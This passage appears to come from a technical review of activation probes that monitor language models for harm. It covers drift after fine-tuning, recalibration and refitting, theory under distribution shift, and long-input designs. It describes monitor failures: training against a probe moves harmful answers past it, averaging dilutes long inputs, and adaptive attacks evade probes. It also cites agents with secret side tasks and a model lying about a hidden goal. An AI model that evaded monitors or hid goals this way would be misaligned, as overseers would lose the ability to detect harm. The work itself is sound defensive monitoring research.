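w·(x + v) = w·x + w·v

so all the scores on a facet change by the same amount, w·v. Correcting K thresholds repairs the monitor, and harmless texts alone are enough to measure each correction, because their average score moves by the same w·v. A rotation is harder to repair because the directions also have to change.

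Random shifts will nearly always cause more false alarms in a monitor with many facets, but in a monitor with one facet they can cause either more false alarms or more missed harm. For example, suppose a shift moves the scores on each facet up or down by one standard deviation at random in the budget table's monitors with K = 1 and K = 30. The single facet's false positive rate becomes either 1.8% or almost zero, with more missed harm in the second case. With 30 independent facets, about half move in the direction that causes more false alarms, and the total false positive rate becomes about 2.1%.

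Fine-tuning can push activations towards the side that a monitor scores as harmless, as it did in the experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. When the monitor stayed fixed, the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the average harmful answer was on the safe side of the boundary. The monitor stopped flagging harmful answers, but the answers' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 16 encoded facets instead of one linear facet did not prevent this.

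That training rewarded this kind of movement, but fine-tuning that doesn't use the monitor can also cause it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, probes fitted before fine-tuning still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995 afterwards, but their accuracy at the old thresholds was at most 60% in 49 of 72 cases. Resetting the thresholds with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so a simple translation can't explain all of the drift.

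### What refitting restores

The most reliable repair is to run the old labelled texts through the new model and refit the monitor. The labels describe the texts, so the builder doesn't need new ones. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this with 750 harmful and 750 harmless BeaverTails answers. Linear probes fitted to the trained models had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the original Llama-3.

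The new probes also worked on other data. For the Llama-3 models, their AUROC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on three other datasets, about the same as before training. When the monitor was updated throughout training, its direction turned by up to about 90°, so changing only the threshold would not have been enough.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a repair that uses no labels. Using pairs of activations, one from the old model and one from the new, it fits a matrix M and a vector c so that Mx + c is close to the old activation when x is the new one. This affine map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance.

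One map can update every facet. Substituting it into w·x ≤ b gives

(Mᵀw)·x ≤ b − w·c

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The new facet is still flat, and the difficulty of finding M and c doesn't depend on K. A general map at d = 4,096 needs at least 4,097 pairs, but these can come from unlabelled text. The builder must keep a copy of the old model or its activations.

The map also carries over the old monitor's mistakes. Neither method can recover information that the model no longer contains. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, one kind of training removed information from the activations, so newly trained probes also lost accuracy.

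### What theory can guarantee

A builder would ideally have proof that a monitor works on new inputs before relying on it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, study learners that can refuse to make this promise. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples of the new inputs, then either accepts and outputs a polytope or rejects. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

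- If the learner accepts, the polytope's error on the new inputs is at most ε, however those inputs differ from the training data.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training data, the learner accepts.

The learner may reject any other inputs, including ones on which the polytope would have worked perfectly.

The learner looks for disagreement between polytopes that fit the training data. It uses that data to find a small space that nearly contains the directions of all K facets, then lists many candidate directions in that space. From these it builds every possible polytope with K facets and keeps those with a low training error. After checking that at least one of them must be accurate on the new inputs, it compares how they classify those inputs. If they all agree on nearly all of them, the learner can use any of the polytopes. If two disagree on 10% of the new inputs,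 at least one is wrong on 5% or more, and the learner rejects because it can't tell which one from the training labels.

The resources required rise steeply with K. The table uses d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, sets hidden constants to 1, and omits logarithmic factors from the first row.

| Requirement | Formula | K = 2 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts, if every facet passes through the mean | dK²/ε² | 7 million | 655 million |
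| New texts, with any thresholds | d^log(K/ε) | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Candidate polytopes to search | (K/ε)^(K²) | 3 million | 10^1,041 |

Klivans and colleagues also prove that statistical-query algorithms need superpolynomial resources for two facets with arbitrary thresholds. The proof requires ε below roughly 1/d⁴, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ at d = 4,096, so it has little bearing on a monitor with 5% error.

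The guarantees hold only if the training activations follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the labels are perfect, and a single polytope correctly labels both the training texts and the new ones. At least a share ε of the training examples must also lie on each side. Real monitors don't meet these conditions. A facet for a very rare harm is a particular problem, because the training data may contain almost no examples of that harm, while many of the new inputs could lie beyond the facet.

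A builder can still use disagreement to detect errors by training several monitors from different seeds and comparing their outputs on recent, unlabelled traffic. If two monitors disagree on 4% of texts, at least one has an error rate of at least 2%. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the monitors may miss the same kind of harm.

### Long documents and agents

Google DeepMind had to deal with shifted inputs when building its probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and conversations with several turns, because training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much. When they also tested on long documents, probes that had worked well on short prompts often failed.

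One reason a probe can miss harmful content in a long input is that averaging scores over all tokens dilutes the high ones. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores 0, and the threshold on the average is 1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2.5, so the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token document the average is 0.005, so the probe misses the same passage.

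Using the highest-scoring token avoids dilution, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If that chance were 0.1% per token and tokens were independent, 18% of harmless 200-token prompts would cause a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real figure would be lower, but a monitor with K facets has K chances of a false alarm at every token.

Kramár and colleagues developed two designs that work better on long inputs. One takes the highest token score in each of several directions and adds these scores up. Unlike a polytope, it doesn't flag a text just because one direction crosses its own threshold. The other averages the scores within windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. Good results across different kinds of input required both the new designs and varied training data.

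They also combined a probe, which decided the clear cases, with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores. The combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was large. False alarms from extra facets do less harm in this setup, because 30,000 of them could lead to second checks instead of refusals. Deliberate evasion remains a serious problem, since none of these techniques significantly reduced the success of attacks that adapted to the monitor.

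More complex probes did well on long inputs in late 2026, but they were detecting lies and sabotage rather than harmful content. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Their most complex probe was a small neural network that combined activations from many tokens and six layers. They tested the probes on AI agents given a secret second task in the SHADE-Arena and BashArena test environments. The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions.

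In one of their tests, a threshold chosen on data like the training set also worked on different data. Two versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

However, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to add a question about the agent's behaviour after each of its actions and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the long BashArena transcripts, general questions led to false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. A builder who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect can't write such a specific question.

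Comparing two answers has an advantage under drift. If both activations move by v, a linear probe's scores both change by w·v, and the difference between them stays the same. The more complex probes aren't linear, so the shift cancels only approximately. A polytope monitor would have to compare the two answers separately on each facet, because they may score highest on different facets.

### The missing test of K

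None of the studies that varied K measured how well the monitor detected harm on shifted inputs. Chen and colleagues tested different values of K against attacks, but only for steering. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* varied K by itself only with monitors that it kept updating. Its comparison of fixed monitors with 1 and 16 facets is the closest to such a test, but the feature space changed along with the number of facets. Uehara and colleagues did not test shifted prompts.

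Using more facets could make a monitor better or worse at recognising new kinds of harm. A monitor with one facet has to rely on what different harms have in common, which should help it recognise a new kind. Several facets could instead specialise in the harms they were trained on, but they could also pick up weaker general directions that one facet would miss.

Leaving out one category at a time would test this. Tran and colleagues used a related design for steering, training on 320 harmful behaviours and testing on 80 others. BeaverTails would allow a stricter test, in which a whole category is new to the monitor.

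For each of the 14 categories, the researcher would remove every text with that label from the training and validation data, even if it also had other labels. The researcher must also train the encoder without that category, because it could learn useful features even from unlabelled examples. Hate speech and discrimination overlap so much that the researcher should also run the test with both left out.

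The researcher would then train monitors with K = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the remaining categories, using five seeds for each K and each held-out category, for a total of 420 monitors. Another 30, trained on all 14 categories with the same total number of examples, would show how much harm the monitors catch at each K when no category is held out. The researcher can compute the language model's activations once and reuse them, so most of the work is training small monitors.

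Every monitor should have a joint false positive rate of 1% on harmless validation texts. The main result is the share of a harm category left out of training that the monitor catches at that rate. Suppose a monitor with one facet catches 70% of a category when it is included in training and 55% when it is left out, while a monitor with 16 facets catches 80% when it is included and 50% when it is left out. A test using only categories included in training would favour 16 facets, although one facet is better at detecting new harm.

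The researcher should test for false alarms in a similar way. If drug abuse is the missing category, the test should include harmless questions about medicines and keep the thresholds fixed. A monitor that flags both the harmful and the harmless questions may only be reacting to an unfamiliar topic. Comparing the monitor's flags with the model's refusals is also useful, because the monitor isn't needed for harmful requests that the model already refuses.

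Having only 14 categories limits the precision of the answer. If the difference between 16 facets and one has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across categories, the average difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the test could detect an average effect of about 3 or 4 points. More seeds would reduce the noise within each category, but finding out whether the result holds generally would require testing more kinds of harm.

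To test how K affects the same monitors under drift, a researcher could run them on a fine-tuned copy of the language model, first unchanged, then with thresholds reset on harmless texts, and finally after refitting. If monitors with larger K lose more accuracy in the first run but recover in the second, the extra facets mainly need more frequent calibration. If they recover only in the third, the facets' directions are out of date, and the monitors would need refitting after every model update.
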